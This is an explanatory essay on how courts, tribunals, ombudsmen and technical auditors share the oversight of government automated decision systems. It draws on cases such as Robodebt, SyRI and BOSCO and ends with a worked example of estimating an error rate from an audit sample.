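# Dividing the oversight of government automated decision systems between administrative review bodies and technical auditors

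## Automated government decisions and the bodies that check them

An automated decision system is software that makes a government decision about a person, or materially shapes one that an official makes. Governments have used such software for decades. By 2004 Australian federal agencies were using it, or planning to, to set tax rates, decide who qualified for family payments, choose which imported goods to inspect at the border and rank defence officers for promotion. *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007) takes these examples from a stocktake by the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body on administrative law (the law governing how officials use their powers). The New South Wales ombudsman has since mapped 275 automated systems in use or in development across the state's public sector, according to *Automated decision-making*, a briefing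 by the law firm Hall & Wilcox. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) pointed out that people often cannot opt out of these systems, which decide for whole populations at once.

Automated decision-making has to be defined broadly. *Automated Decision-making* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025), the current guide for federal agencies, includes software that only recommends an outcome, summarises a file or pulls in data from elsewhere. An official may still sign the letter, but in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, warned that the official may be doing little more than signing. He attributed this to the practical difficulty of checking what a computer has done and to people's habit of trusting it.

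A rules-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as a program that calculates a benefit payment from a formula in an Act of parliament. Most federal systems in Australia are relatively simple ones of this kind, according to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Such systems can still be very large. McMillan reported that the system that processed veterans' compensation claims in 2007 took officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and over 9,700 rules.

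A learned model derives its behaviour from data. A familiar example is biometric software that judges whether a person is who they claim to be. The Attorney-General's Department also described a hypothetical payment open to anyone with a "charitable purpose". The model would use earlier applications and the decisions on them to infer whether a new application qualifies, without a written definition of what counts as charitable. Even its programmers might be unable to give the reasons for a particular result.

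A lawyer can compare a written rule with the Act to see whether they match, at least for one rule at a time. A learned model has no such rule to read, so whoever checks it has to study its training data and the results it produces.

### Who checks a government decision

If a computer cancels a woman's disability payment, she can ask a court for judicial review. The court will decide whether the agency had the legal power to cancel the payment and used it lawfully. If not, the court can set the cancellation aside, and it usually leaves the agency to decide again. Depending on the Act, she may also be able to ask a tribunal for merits review, in which the tribunal considers the facts and the law afresh and can replace a wrong decision with the correct one. Some Acts let an official substitute a new decision for the computer's, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated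 decision making* (2026) asks officials who commission such legislation to consider whether merits review will cover the new decision.

An ombudsman investigates complaints about how agencies behave. An audit office examines public spending and administration for parliament, generally programme by programme. A data protection authority enforces the law on personal information. A technical auditor examines a system's code, data and outputs, and may be a contractor, a university team or a unit inside one of the other bodies. Powers differ from country to country, but the general pattern is this:

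| Body | What starts its work | What it can demand | What it can order | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court (judicial review) | An application, usually from a person affected | Evidence relevant to the case | That an unlawful decision be set aside and made again | Publishes its judgment; higher courts hear appeals |
| Tribunal (merits review) | An application from a person affected | The agency's file and evidence on the case | A new decision in place of the old one | Gives its decision to the parties; courts can correct legal errors |
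| Ombudsman | A complaint, or its own initiative | Records, answers and access to premises | Usually nothing binding; it recommends | The agency, and parliament if need be |
| Audit office | Its own work programme | Records and access to premises | Usually nothing binding; it recommends | Parliament |
| Data protection authority | A complaint, or its own initiative | Information on how an agency handles personal data | Often corrective steps, sometimes penalties | Parliament or government, depending on the country |
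| Technical auditor | A contract, an instruction or a legal duty | Whatever the contract or law allows | Nothing on its own authority | Whoever engaged it |

The column on what starts the work matters because courts and tribunals wait for somebody to bring a case, and that person has to know that something went wrong. In New South Wales, people complained to the state ombudsman that the debt collection agency, Revenue NSW, had taken money from their bank accounts over unpaid fines, in some cases leaving nothing for rent or groceries. None of them complained about software, because none knew it was involved. The ombudsman discovered it during the investigation (NSW Ombudsman, *The new machinery of government*, 2021).

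The case also shows the limits of a recommendation. The ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW get expert legal advice on the system. Eleven months later the agency had not done so, because it thought changes it had already made fixed any legal problem. The ombudsman then sought advice from senior counsel, who confirmed the office's doubts about whether the system was lawful.

An ombudsman has an unusually broad remit. A court generally reviews a decision, while the New South Wales ombudsman can investigate any administrative conduct, including the choice to adopt an automated system, the data behind it and whether anyone tested it. It can also criticise conduct that is legal but unjust or oppressive.

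An Act that took effect on 15 February 2025 strengthened the Commonwealth Ombudsman's powers after a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus described the aim as "full, free and direct access to records". The bill included remote access to agency computers, using an account and password or a laptop that the agency supplies, iTnews reported in *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. Paul Fletcher (2024), an opposition member of parliament, told the House of Representatives that the new power was modelled on one the Auditor-General already had, which in practice allows entry to agency premises. Remote access lets an investigator see a system, but testing it takes further skills that the Act cannot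 supply.

The data protection authority has a narrower interest, but it covers almost every system that handles personal information. Under Australia's Privacy Act, agencies must take reasonable steps to keep the information they use accurate, up to date and complete, including inferences that software draws about a person. From 10 December 2026, their privacy policies must also list the kinds of significant decisions they substantially automate and the kinds of personal information involved.

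The technical auditor's role is less settled. The Robodebt royal commission came close to defining it in 2023, when it recommended that the government consider setting up or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body would examine "their technical aspects", bias and ease of use, as well as fairness, which courts also decide.

### Four standards for a machine decision

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance holds automated systems to four principles of administrative law: legality, fairness, rationality and transparency. These principles apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision, but it takes some work to determine how to apply them to a computer.

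Legality requires that the agency have power to make the decision and authority to automate it. Somebody must also answer for the result. Federal policy is that an Act authorising automation should name a responsible person by position, typically by treating the computer's decision as that person's own, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), an earlier version of the drafting advice. The code must also match the law. The Attorney-General's Department lists errors that range from typing slips to logic that oversimplifies or misunderstands an Act. A system that was lawful when it was built can also become unlawful. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute, in *Automation*,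 described the problem as a system that had not changed with the law. Because a backdated claim may fall under the law of an earlier year, the guide recommends that systems be able to run earlier versions of the rules.

Fairness traditionally means that a person gets a hearing from an unbiased decision-maker. For automated decisions, the guide turns this into steps such as considering whether to notify people beforehand, letting them dispute data from third parties and giving them a way to challenge the result. The legal rule against bias is harder to apply to a program because it concerns the mind of a particular decision-maker, or how that mind would appear to others, and a program has no such mind. The NSW Ombudsman thought it unclear whether software that systematically disadvantages one group would break the rule. The software's decisions might still be unlawful because they rest on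 an irrelevant factor or breach discrimination law.

A rational decision answers the right question using relevant and reliable material. *Computer says no* (Hogan-Doran, 2017) quotes Justice Downes on three ordinary ways computers fail to do this: someone enters the wrong data, enters the right data wrongly, or programs the computer incorrectly. The Ombudsman's guide adds badly designed forms. If a screen offers too few possible answers, the system may decide without a fact that mattered, and nobody will notice. Staff can make things worse, as McMillan, then Commonwealth Ombudsman, showed in a 2007 address describing officers who believed a computer's record that no letter had arrived when the record was wrong.

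To be transparent, an agency must give reasons that the person affected can follow, not just a printout of the outcome. The guide calls for a plain-English statement of reasons, backed by an audit trail (a record of each step the system took) that users cannot alter. It also recommends openness about business rules, the instructions that translate law and policy into steps for the software. But it acknowledges that disclosing these rules does not show whether the programmers implemented them correctly, and it leaves the agency to check that with test cases. Transparency is even harder to achieve with learned models. Anderson argues that complexity does not excuse an agency from giving reasons. He would accept a short, accurate account of what went into the model and a simplified account of how it works, and he suggested that the law could prohibit systems for which an agency cannot provide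 real transparency.

### The 2004 report and the question of discretion

Lawyers had set out most of this before learned models became a concern for government. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, with 27 best-practice principles based on five values: the four above and efficiency. Hogan-Doran calls the council one of the first bodies of its kind to consider the subject. Perry (2010) traces the five values to a guide on conduct that the council wrote for tribunal members in 2001, so the council was applying to software a standard it had already set for people.

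Its best-known principle concerns discretion, the room an Act leaves for judgement. An Act may give an official several options, or ask whether someone is a "fit and proper person". Two careful officials can weigh the same facts differently and both act lawfully. The council advised, in words Anderson quotes, that "where discretion is exercisable" the process "should not be fully automated". Software could help an official through the issues, but the official had to decide. Full automation risks what lawyers call fettering, where a program applies fixed criteria to everybody and no one considers the individual case as the Act requires.

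The National Welfare Rights Network wanted the council to go further. It argued at the time that no logic tree could cover every possibility and that rule-based systems had no proper place in administrative decisions, as CIO Australia reported in *Government review finds humans better experts than software*. But the volume of work favoured automation. Centrelink, the federal welfare agency, had carried out more than 4.4 million reviews of eligibility and entitlement in the 2003 financial year. The network's argument may hold for decisions that involve discretion, but it is much weaker when applied to a payment formula that requires no judgment.

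The principle against automating discretion has survived, but its limits have changed. In the 2019 edition of *Automated Decision-making*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman left open whether agencies could automate a discretion that only worked in a person's favour. In the 2025 edition, the Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice, because the courts have still not given a definitive answer. Anderson wants an outright ban. In September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill that would prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with exceptions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a parliamentary tracking site.

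The council's report led to a practical guide in 2007, which the ombudsman's office produced with the national audit office, the privacy commissioner and the government's information technology office. McMillan said that no single agency or perspective could have produced it. That kind of cooperation is still needed. In 2021 the NSW Ombudsman warned that experts in either the technology or administrative law may lack experience in the other.

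Dividing the oversight of an automated decision system means deciding which checks need legal judgement, which need technical testing, and who should do each. Whether parliament meant to let a computer exercise a power is a legal question that testing code will not settle. Technical testing is needed to check whether thousands of interacting rules produce the right payment for every claimant, because a judge cannot find that out by reading an Act. Bias needs both kinds of work, since a test can measure how differently a system treats two groups, but someone must then decide whether the law permits the difference.

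## What courts, tribunals and ombudsmen can establish, and where they stop

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculated that about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached an outside tribunal. People may assume a computer-generated debt is right if the letter does not show how it was calculated. Australian law requires those who doubt it to ask the agency for a review before they can go to a tribunal. Nobody knows how many people gave up after that internal review. The department had not labelled Robodebt debts in its files, so to count the tribunal cases, officials had to search by hand for people whose recorded earnings were suspiciously steady from one fortnight to the next.

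When someone challenges a debt calculated by an agency's computer system, a tribunal can examine their payslips and the agency's file, and cancel the debt if the figure is wrong. But the tribunal member often cannot tell whether the error came from a typing mistake in that file or from a rule the agency is applying to half a million other people.

A person who challenges an automated outcome in court may have to show that anybody made a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that a "decision" under Australia's main judicial review statute must involve a mental process of deliberation. *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (Ng, 2021) concluded that a fully automated outcome is therefore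 unlikely to count, which gives agencies a perverse reason to take people out of the process. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought that computers were making it outdated to expect a human mind behind every decision. Where parliament has passed an Act that treats a computer's output as an official's own decision, the problem should not arise.

The reviewer will probably start with the agency's statement of reasons. An official may write that statement from the Act and the person's file without looking at the program, so it can describe the law correctly while the program does something else. Ng also reports the legal scholar Janina Boughey's argument that a tribunal member who cannot understand an automated decision might not accept it as the "correct or preferable" one, which is the test in merits review. Rejecting the decision would help the person who appealed, but it would not fix any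 fault in the system.

An ombudsman can look beyond a single case, but ombudsmen, like courts and tribunals, employ mostly lawyers and investigators. Ng warned that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would need technical expertise and proper funding to keep examining automated systems. If a company supplied the software, the agency may not have the documents an investigator needs.

A tribunal may cancel one person's debt, but the computer can still send the same debt letter to other people unless the agency changes the system.

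Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen face four separate limits: skill, access, mandate and scale. Skill is whether the people on the reviewing body can understand and test a system. Access is whether they can obtain its code, data and documents. Mandate is whether the law lets them ask the relevant question and order something in response to the answer. Scale is whether they see enough cases to notice a pattern, and whether their ruling helps everyone with the same problem. An ombudsman who lacks skill can hire a data scientist, but that will achieve little if the vendor withholds the code or if the people affected never find out that something went wrong.

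### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt is the best-known failure of this kind of review, and a lack of technical skill had little to do with it. The scheme compared a person's income in tax office records with the income they had reported to Centrelink each fortnight. Centrelink had matched these records before, but its staff had investigated the discrepancies. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain them instead, at first through an online system. If the person did not supply fortnightly figures, the system could spread the tax office's total evenly over the period it covered.

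The $5,200 debt could arise under a benefit, simpler than the real ones, that pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no other income. The first $200 of wages in a fortnight does not affect the payment, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 in all, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing until the end of June and receives the full $600 for 13 fortnights. She has been paid correctly and owes nothing. But the tax office's record shows only that she earned $26,000 in the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

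| Period | Real wage per fortnight | Averaged wage per fortnight | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December, 13 fortnights | $2,000 | $1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| January to June, 13 fortnights | $0 | $1,000 | $600 | $200 |

On paper she now has $1,000 of wages in every fortnight she was out of work. Taking off the first $200 leaves $800, and half of that is $400. The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her $400 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $5,200.

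Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. It goes wrong for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits. Carney notes that the departments already held data contradicting the assumption of steady incomes. The scheme also reversed the burden of proof by making the woman show that she did not owe the money, when the law required the government to show that she did.

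Finding this fault did not require reading code. The program averaged incomes as its designers intended, so a technical auditor who only compared it with its specification would have passed it. An auditor who compared the debts it calculated with real payslips would have found the error quickly, but so would anyone who looked carefully at one casual worker's file.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard welfare appeals, did find it. Carney, then a member, was among those who ruled in 2017 that an average did not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, so Centrelink had not proved the debt. The people who brought those cases won, but the government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. Carney says it chose not to appeal so that the public would not learn of the rulings, since the tribunal's lower tier did not routinely publish its welfare decisions.

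To address this failure, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance welfare decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that the departments set up systems to bring such decisions to their senior officials' attention. This mattered because of the scheme's scale and speed. One in 2,000 of Robodebt's 794,000 debts is roughly 400 cases, and at its height the scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, so it could produce another 400 within hours.

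The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the scheme as a whole without waiting for a test case, and reported in 2017. Ng recounts that the office criticised the "fairness, transparency and usability of the online system" and found that better project management, design and user testing could have prevented many of the problems. In a 2019 follow-up, it found that the departments had made significant progress on its recommendations. Ng regards this as vigilant oversight. Carney objects that the Ombudsman failed to examine whether the scheme was legal, and later court orders support him. Making the website easier to use could not fix the scheme's use of averages as proof of people's earnings.

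Limited access to information may also have played a part. The Royal Commission recommended that agency heads have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, that an agency's lawyers oversee its responses, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the agency. These recommendations suggest that the office had relied too much on what the departments chose to give it.

The scheme was finally defeated on a point of law when the Federal Court declared a Robodebt decision unlawful in *Amato v Commonwealth* on 27 November 2019. The decision was irrational in the legal sense because it rested on no evidence capable of proving the debt. The government consented to the orders, so there was no trial and no competing evidence from software experts. A class action followed for the 526,000 people affected. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and Carney puts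 the total at $2.4 billion after a further settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026.

A court case about one woman's debt therefore helped hundreds of thousands of people, but only after the scheme had run for more than three years. Courts can rule faster. Carney cites *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case in which the High Court ruled within months on the refusal of unemployment payments over the summer to people who had just left school. In his submission to the Attorney-General's Department, Anderson argued that agencies should plan for mass errors before they automate, for example by being ready to waive debts on the same scale as the computer can raise them.

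Australia has since tried to connect individual cases to wider faults. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can refer a systemic problem to ministers, department heads or the Administrative Review Council, and an agency has three months to report what it has done. The first referral to the council concerned a ruling that officials had apparently allocated a person's earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, but the council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. Carney doubts the new power will be enough, because nothing guarantees an agency will correct the problem and so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful automatic cancellations of income support that the Ombudsman reported on in 2025.

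### Ruling on a system the judges cannot examine

Robodebt's method was simple enough to understand from a single file. Judges in The Hague faced a harder problem in 2020, when civil society groups challenged SyRI (System Risk Indication). This Dutch system combined personal data from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation of possible benefit, tax or labour law violations. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

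In *NJCM v The State of the Netherlands* (2020), the challengers described SyRI as large-scale data mining with software that could teach itself, while the government described it as a much simpler comparison of records. The District Court of The Hague said that it could not determine whether the government's description was correct, because it had not seen the model.

The court still ruled against the government. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is proportionate. The court held that the SyRI legislation failed this test because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court recognised a risk of discrimination. But without access to the model, it could not assess whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

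The judgment shows how a court can work around a lack of access. The court made the government bear the consequences of choosing to keep the model secret, and it removed the legal basis for the whole system, which a technical auditor could not have ordered. But the court could not tell anybody whether SyRI had treated them fairly. The outcome would have been the same for a similar model that was run well, or if SyRI had been worse than its critics feared.

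The English Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion on different grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer decided what to do about each match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged the practice, partly under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work may affect people of different races and sexes.

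Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that a learned model can become biased if some groups are missing or rare in its training data. He could not say whether this model was biased because he had no access to the data, which the manufacturer considered commercially confidential. The court accepted that a company might have good reasons for secrecy, but held that these did not excuse the police from their own duty. The police had breached that duty, whether or not the software was biased, because they had never tried to satisfy themselves, through their own tests or anyone else's, that it did not have an unacceptable bias.

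A duty to check suits judges well, because they don't need to test a system themselves to establish that nobody else did. But the next police force may produce a test, and the court would then need technical help to decide whether the force tested enough faces of each kind, under realistic conditions and with a sensible threshold for a match. If the court asked only whether a test took place, it could approve a bad one.

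### Documents that stay with the vendor

Some agencies have no model to disclose, unlike the government in the SyRI case, which had one and refused to disclose it. In Victoria, a person identified only as EC3 applied to a state programme that offered training and a placement in a digital job. The department had hired a recruitment company to select the participants, and that company used a second company's behavioural interview tool. The tool's owner sent the recruiters a ranked list of scores, and the recruiters set a cut-off and decided who went through.

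EC3 asked the department for the report on the interview. Victoria's Information Commissioner ruled on the request in *'EC3' and Department of Jobs, Precincts and Regions* (Bluemmel, 2022). Under the state's freedom of information law, an agency counts as possessing a document held elsewhere if it has a right to obtain or deal with it. The Commissioner looked at the contracts and found that the department had no such right. Neither the department nor the recruiters had the report or could access the interview tool. EC3 received parts of a privacy assessment and of the contract with the recruitment company, but not an explanation of the score.

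*O'Brien v Secretary, Department of Communities and Justice* (2022), a New South Wales tribunal case about a program that calculated private rental subsidies, had a similar result. Anderson's submission described both cases as examples of people who wanted to understand a decision but could not use freedom of information law to do so because a third party held the information. However, EC3 had asked for a personal interview report, not an account of how the tool worked. The ruling in EC3's case is therefore narrower than Anderson's summary implies, but an applicant who cannot obtain their own assessment is unlikely to obtain the method behind it.

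Skill cannot solve this problem of access. The solution is largely in procurement, because the Victorian ruling depended on what the contracts allowed. A department that reserves a right to a system's records when it buys the system will find it harder to say later that it does not hold them.

Public bodies can sometimes withhold source code even when they own it. In *Cordover and Australian Electoral Commission* (2015), an Australian tribunal accepted that source code the electoral commission had developed itself was a trade secret. Ng points out that the commission had limited the code's circulation and used it commercially. If a public body can rely on that exemption, she argues, a private vendor almost certainly can. Requests can also take years. A case note from the law firm Sparke Helmore, *Tennant and Secretary, Department of Employment and Workplace Relations*, describes a request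 made in May 2020 for documents about a tool that classifies job seekers. The tribunal issued its decision in 2026.

Spain's supreme court took a different view of source code in September 2025. The case was about BOSCO, a rules-based system that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO reports that the person qualifies, that the person does not, or that it could not complete the check. It gives a reason only when it could not complete the check, so it does not explain rejections.

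Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public bodies, discovered a problem with BOSCO after making its own app to help people apply for the discount. According to an article published by LUMSA, a university in Rome, the app and BOSCO did not always give the same results. Civio told the courts that BOSCO wrongly rejected widows and required a form of consent from large families that the law did not. Comparing two independent versions of the same rules is a basic software test, and a private foundation did it before any public overseer had established the problem.

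Civio (2025) recounts the seven years that followed. Civio asked the ministry for the source code in 2018 and got no answer. In February 2019 the national transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not to the code, which it regarded as intellectual property. Two courts upheld the refusal, in 2021 and 2024, and added that publishing the code would endanger security. The government also argued that BOSCO was only a tool within an ordinary administrative procedure, and that anyone could still challenge the final decision.

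The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) rejected that argument. The judges said that a person who receives no reasons will find it hard to complain effectively, and that errors in an automated system multiply. A description of what BOSCO was supposed to do was not enough, because somebody had to see its instructions to check whether they matched the legal conditions for the discount. The government's claim to intellectual property carried less weight because it had written the program for a public purpose and was not competing in a market. The court suggested that a confidentiality agreement or a ban on other uses could deal with much of the remaining risk.

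The judges also reasoned that Spain had no independent authority to make sure such programs worked properly. Apart from going to court, people could check on them only through access to the code. The ruling in effect let a foundation do work that no public body was doing.

The court did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly rejected anyone. Civio would have to establish that by comparing the code with the regulations, but it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*.

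Anderson proposed that if agencies do not publish their business rules and algorithms, somebody independent should still be able to examine them. He pointed to security assessments by ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, which the Administrative Review Tribunal can review while keeping sensitive information secret. A similar arrangement could let a tribunal consider a vendor's code without giving it to competitors, though the tribunal would still need someone who could read the code.

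### Expert evidence and its limits

Courts have long used expert witnesses to decide disputes about subjects that judges do not understand, such as patents, surgery and collapsed buildings. The parties call and cross-examine these experts. There is no obvious reason to treat software differently, and two American cases support that view.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho who received support at home through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state used a formula to set each person's annual budget, and it cut some people's budgets without giving them a usable explanation. It at first treated the formula as a trade secret, but the plaintiffs obtained it through the litigation. Experts then examined the formula and the data behind it. They found serious flaws in the data, including records so incomplete or implausible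 that the state had discarded many of them before building the formula.

In 2016 the federal court held that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of support, in breach of the constitutional right to due process. This finding about how the system performed went further than the rulings on SyRI or the South Wales cameras. To make it, the judge needed competent statisticians with access to the material and a legal rule that made their findings relevant, but he did not need to be a statistician himself. Because the case was a class action, the ruling covered about 4,000 people rather than a single budget.

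A case from Houston shows why access to a system's workings matters. The city's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The scores were statistical estimates of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the calculations. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert testified that nobody could verify the scores without the company's equations, code and assumptions, and the district had no evidence to the contrary.

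The court allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way of finding out whether their scores were wrong. It did not find that any score was wrong. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score, so a tribunal could not have corrected one teacher's score in isolation. The judge thought that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the district could not then use the scores to end people's careers. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

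Expert evidence can also mislead a court that hears it from only one side. In the BOSCO case, the government produced two reports. In one, the head of the technical unit that ran the system warned that attackers who studied the code could steal personal data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, the National Cryptologic Centre, the state's information security agency, said that disclosure makes the vulnerabilities in any program more severe. The lower courts accepted both reports, and the appeal court observed that Civio could have offered its own technical evidence.

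The Tribunal Supremo had no power to reopen those findings of fact, but it could decide the case without doing so. The judges reasoned that if disclosure makes any program less secure, that risk cannot by itself justify secrecy, because otherwise nobody could ever obtain source code from the government. They added that outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. They could see without technical training that the experts had described a general danger and said little about BOSCO in particular.

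Courts can therefore deal with software to some extent. A court with experts and access to the system can find that a formula is unreliable, and even without access it can hold that a government may not rely on a system that nobody can check. Lack of skill is the easiest of the four limits to overcome, at least in a large case with well-funded lawyers. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the Idaho plaintiffs, and the Houston teachers had the support of their union.

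The woman with the $5,200 debt has neither. A statistician's report could easily cost more than she is said to owe. Australian welfare appeals are free and informal so that people can bring them without a lawyer, which leaves little room for rival experts on a computer model. Public funding for test cases would help, and the Royal Commission asked the government to take account of legal aid services' public interest work when it next reviewed their funding. But most people would still appeal without an expert.

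Experts in court also work on the question the parties have raised. In Idaho they examined the formula because people had lost enough support to notice and had found lawyers. If a program underpaid everyone by a few dollars, or failed only for an unusual combination of circumstances, there might never be a case. A court's findings also concern the version of the system in evidence, and the agency may change the software before the court rules. European Union law now lets certain rights bodies request tests of some systems, but somebody still has to decide which test cases to run, what to compare the results with and how large an error matters.

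## What a technical audit does, step by step

A technical audit compares what an automated decision system did with what it should have done, over enough cases to estimate how often the two differ. Few audits include every step described here. An agency may pay only for a review of the code, and an outside researcher may see only the results.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agency uses software to decide applications for a rent subsidy. Last year it made 200,000 decisions, each about a different person. Some applicants complained, and the agency has hired an auditor to find out how many decisions were wrong. The work would depend on the type of system:

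| Step | Rules-based system | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope and version | Identify the code and the tables of rates and limits in force on each date | Identify the trained model, its training data and the score at which officials act |
| Trace the rules | Link each rule to a provision of the Act | Link the model's purpose, inputs and use to the Act, since it has no separate rules |
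| Check the data | Look for missing, outdated or mismatched records | Also check whom the training data leaves out and whether its past outcomes were right |
| Re-run past cases | Expect identical results | Expect matching scores, and also test cases the model did not train on |
| Re-decide a random sample | Compare each result with the correct legal answer | Compare each prediction with what really happened, which may take an investigation |
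| Compare groups | Look for rules that affect one group more | Also compare how often the model is wrong about each group |
| Check changes and monitoring | Retest when the law or code changes | Also retest after retraining, or when the applicants change |

### From the Act to the code

The auditor first establishes which decisions to examine, what period they cover, and which version of the software made them. If the agency updated the program in March, testing today's code may reveal nothing about February's decisions. The auditor therefore needs a dated list of versions, including the tables of rents and income limits that the program reads. The auditor then sets out the scope of the audit in writing. A scope that covers only the software can mislead, because where officials choose which of the computer's recommendations to follow, the process can be unfair even if the program is correct.

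The next step is to check traceability, the ability to link each rule in the code to the legal provision that authorises it. This requires the Act, the policy manual, the program's specification (the written description of what it should do) and the code itself. It usually takes a lawyer and a programmer, who produce a table with a row for each rule. The table shows which rules have no legal source and which provisions nobody programmed. In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte found such links missing when it reviewed a system that penalises job seekers.

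Errors can enter at each translation. Suppose the Act counts income from the four weeks before an application. The policy manual shortens this to "last month's income", and the programmer adds up income from the previous calendar month. A man loses his job on 30 April and applies on 20 May. The Act counts only his wages from 22 April onwards, but the program counts his wages for the whole of April, so it may refuse him. An auditor who compared the code only with the manual would find no fault.

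A program can include every rule, each matching its provision, and still calculate the wrong payment if it applies a cap before a deduction when the Act requires the reverse. With a learned model, the auditor can check whether the law permits each input and how officials use the score, but must run the model to learn how it combines the inputs.

### Checking the data and re-running old cases

To check the data, the auditor compares a sample of the system's records with the original evidence, such as payslips and leases. This shows how often each field is wrong or empty, and for whom. Data that passes this check may still measure the wrong thing, as Robodebt's annual income figures did.

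Records that pass between agencies need particular attention. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, a master's thesis on Dutch social security, Segeren (2024) found that agencies often exchange data, although they use it for different purposes and its quality varies. For example, one agency's "address" may mean the place where someone is registered, while another agency needs to know where that person sleeps. The people affected have difficulty tracing the resulting problems.

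If the system uses a learned model, the auditor also has to find out where the training examples came from. A fraud model usually learns from past investigations. If officials investigated one neighbourhood more than others, they will have found more fraud there, and the model may rate its residents as riskier even if fraud is equally common everywhere. Testing the model against the same investigations would make it look accurate.

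The auditor can then re-run past cases. This requires the right version of the software, the inputs as they stood on the day of each decision, and a test computer that cannot send letters to real people. Re-running all 200,000 decisions may take little more effort than re-running a hundred. The auditor should add invented cases at the edges of the rules, such as an income one euro above the limit.

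A perfect match proves only that the agency can reproduce its decisions, because a faulty program will repeat its mistakes. A better test, like Civio's comparison of its own app with BOSCO, uses a second program that someone else wrote directly from the Act. Even then, both programmers may have misread the same unclear provision. The auditor must also check that the agency has not overwritten old inputs with later corrections, because that would make the original decision look inexplicable or hide the error that caused it.

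### A worked hypothetical: 20 wrong decisions in a random 1,000

To estimate how many decisions were wrong, the auditor needs people to decide some of them again. In the rent subsidy example, the auditor draws 1,000 of the 200,000 decisions at random and gives the original evidence to experienced officials from outside the team that runs the system. Two officials decide each case separately, and a third settles disagreements. None of them sees the computer's answer, which could sway them. They conclude that 20 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong.

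The estimated error rate, p, is 20 divided by 1,000, or 2%. Applied to all 200,000 decisions, that is about 4,000 people. Another random sample would probably contain a slightly different number of errors, so the auditor also calculates a 95% interval. With n as the sample size, the usual formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

= 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000)

= 0.02 ± 0.0087

The interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, or roughly 2,300 to 5,700 people. If the auditor drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval's width depends mainly on the sample size, not the total number of decisions the sample was drawn from. To halve the width, the auditor would need about four times as many cases.

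This formula is an approximation and works less well when errors are rare. The Wilson interval, an alternative, gives 1.3% to 3.1% for the same sample. If the officials had found no errors, the simple formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which clearly understates the uncertainty. A common rule of thumb for that case puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size. Here that is 0.3%, so as many as 600 people could still have received a wrong decision.

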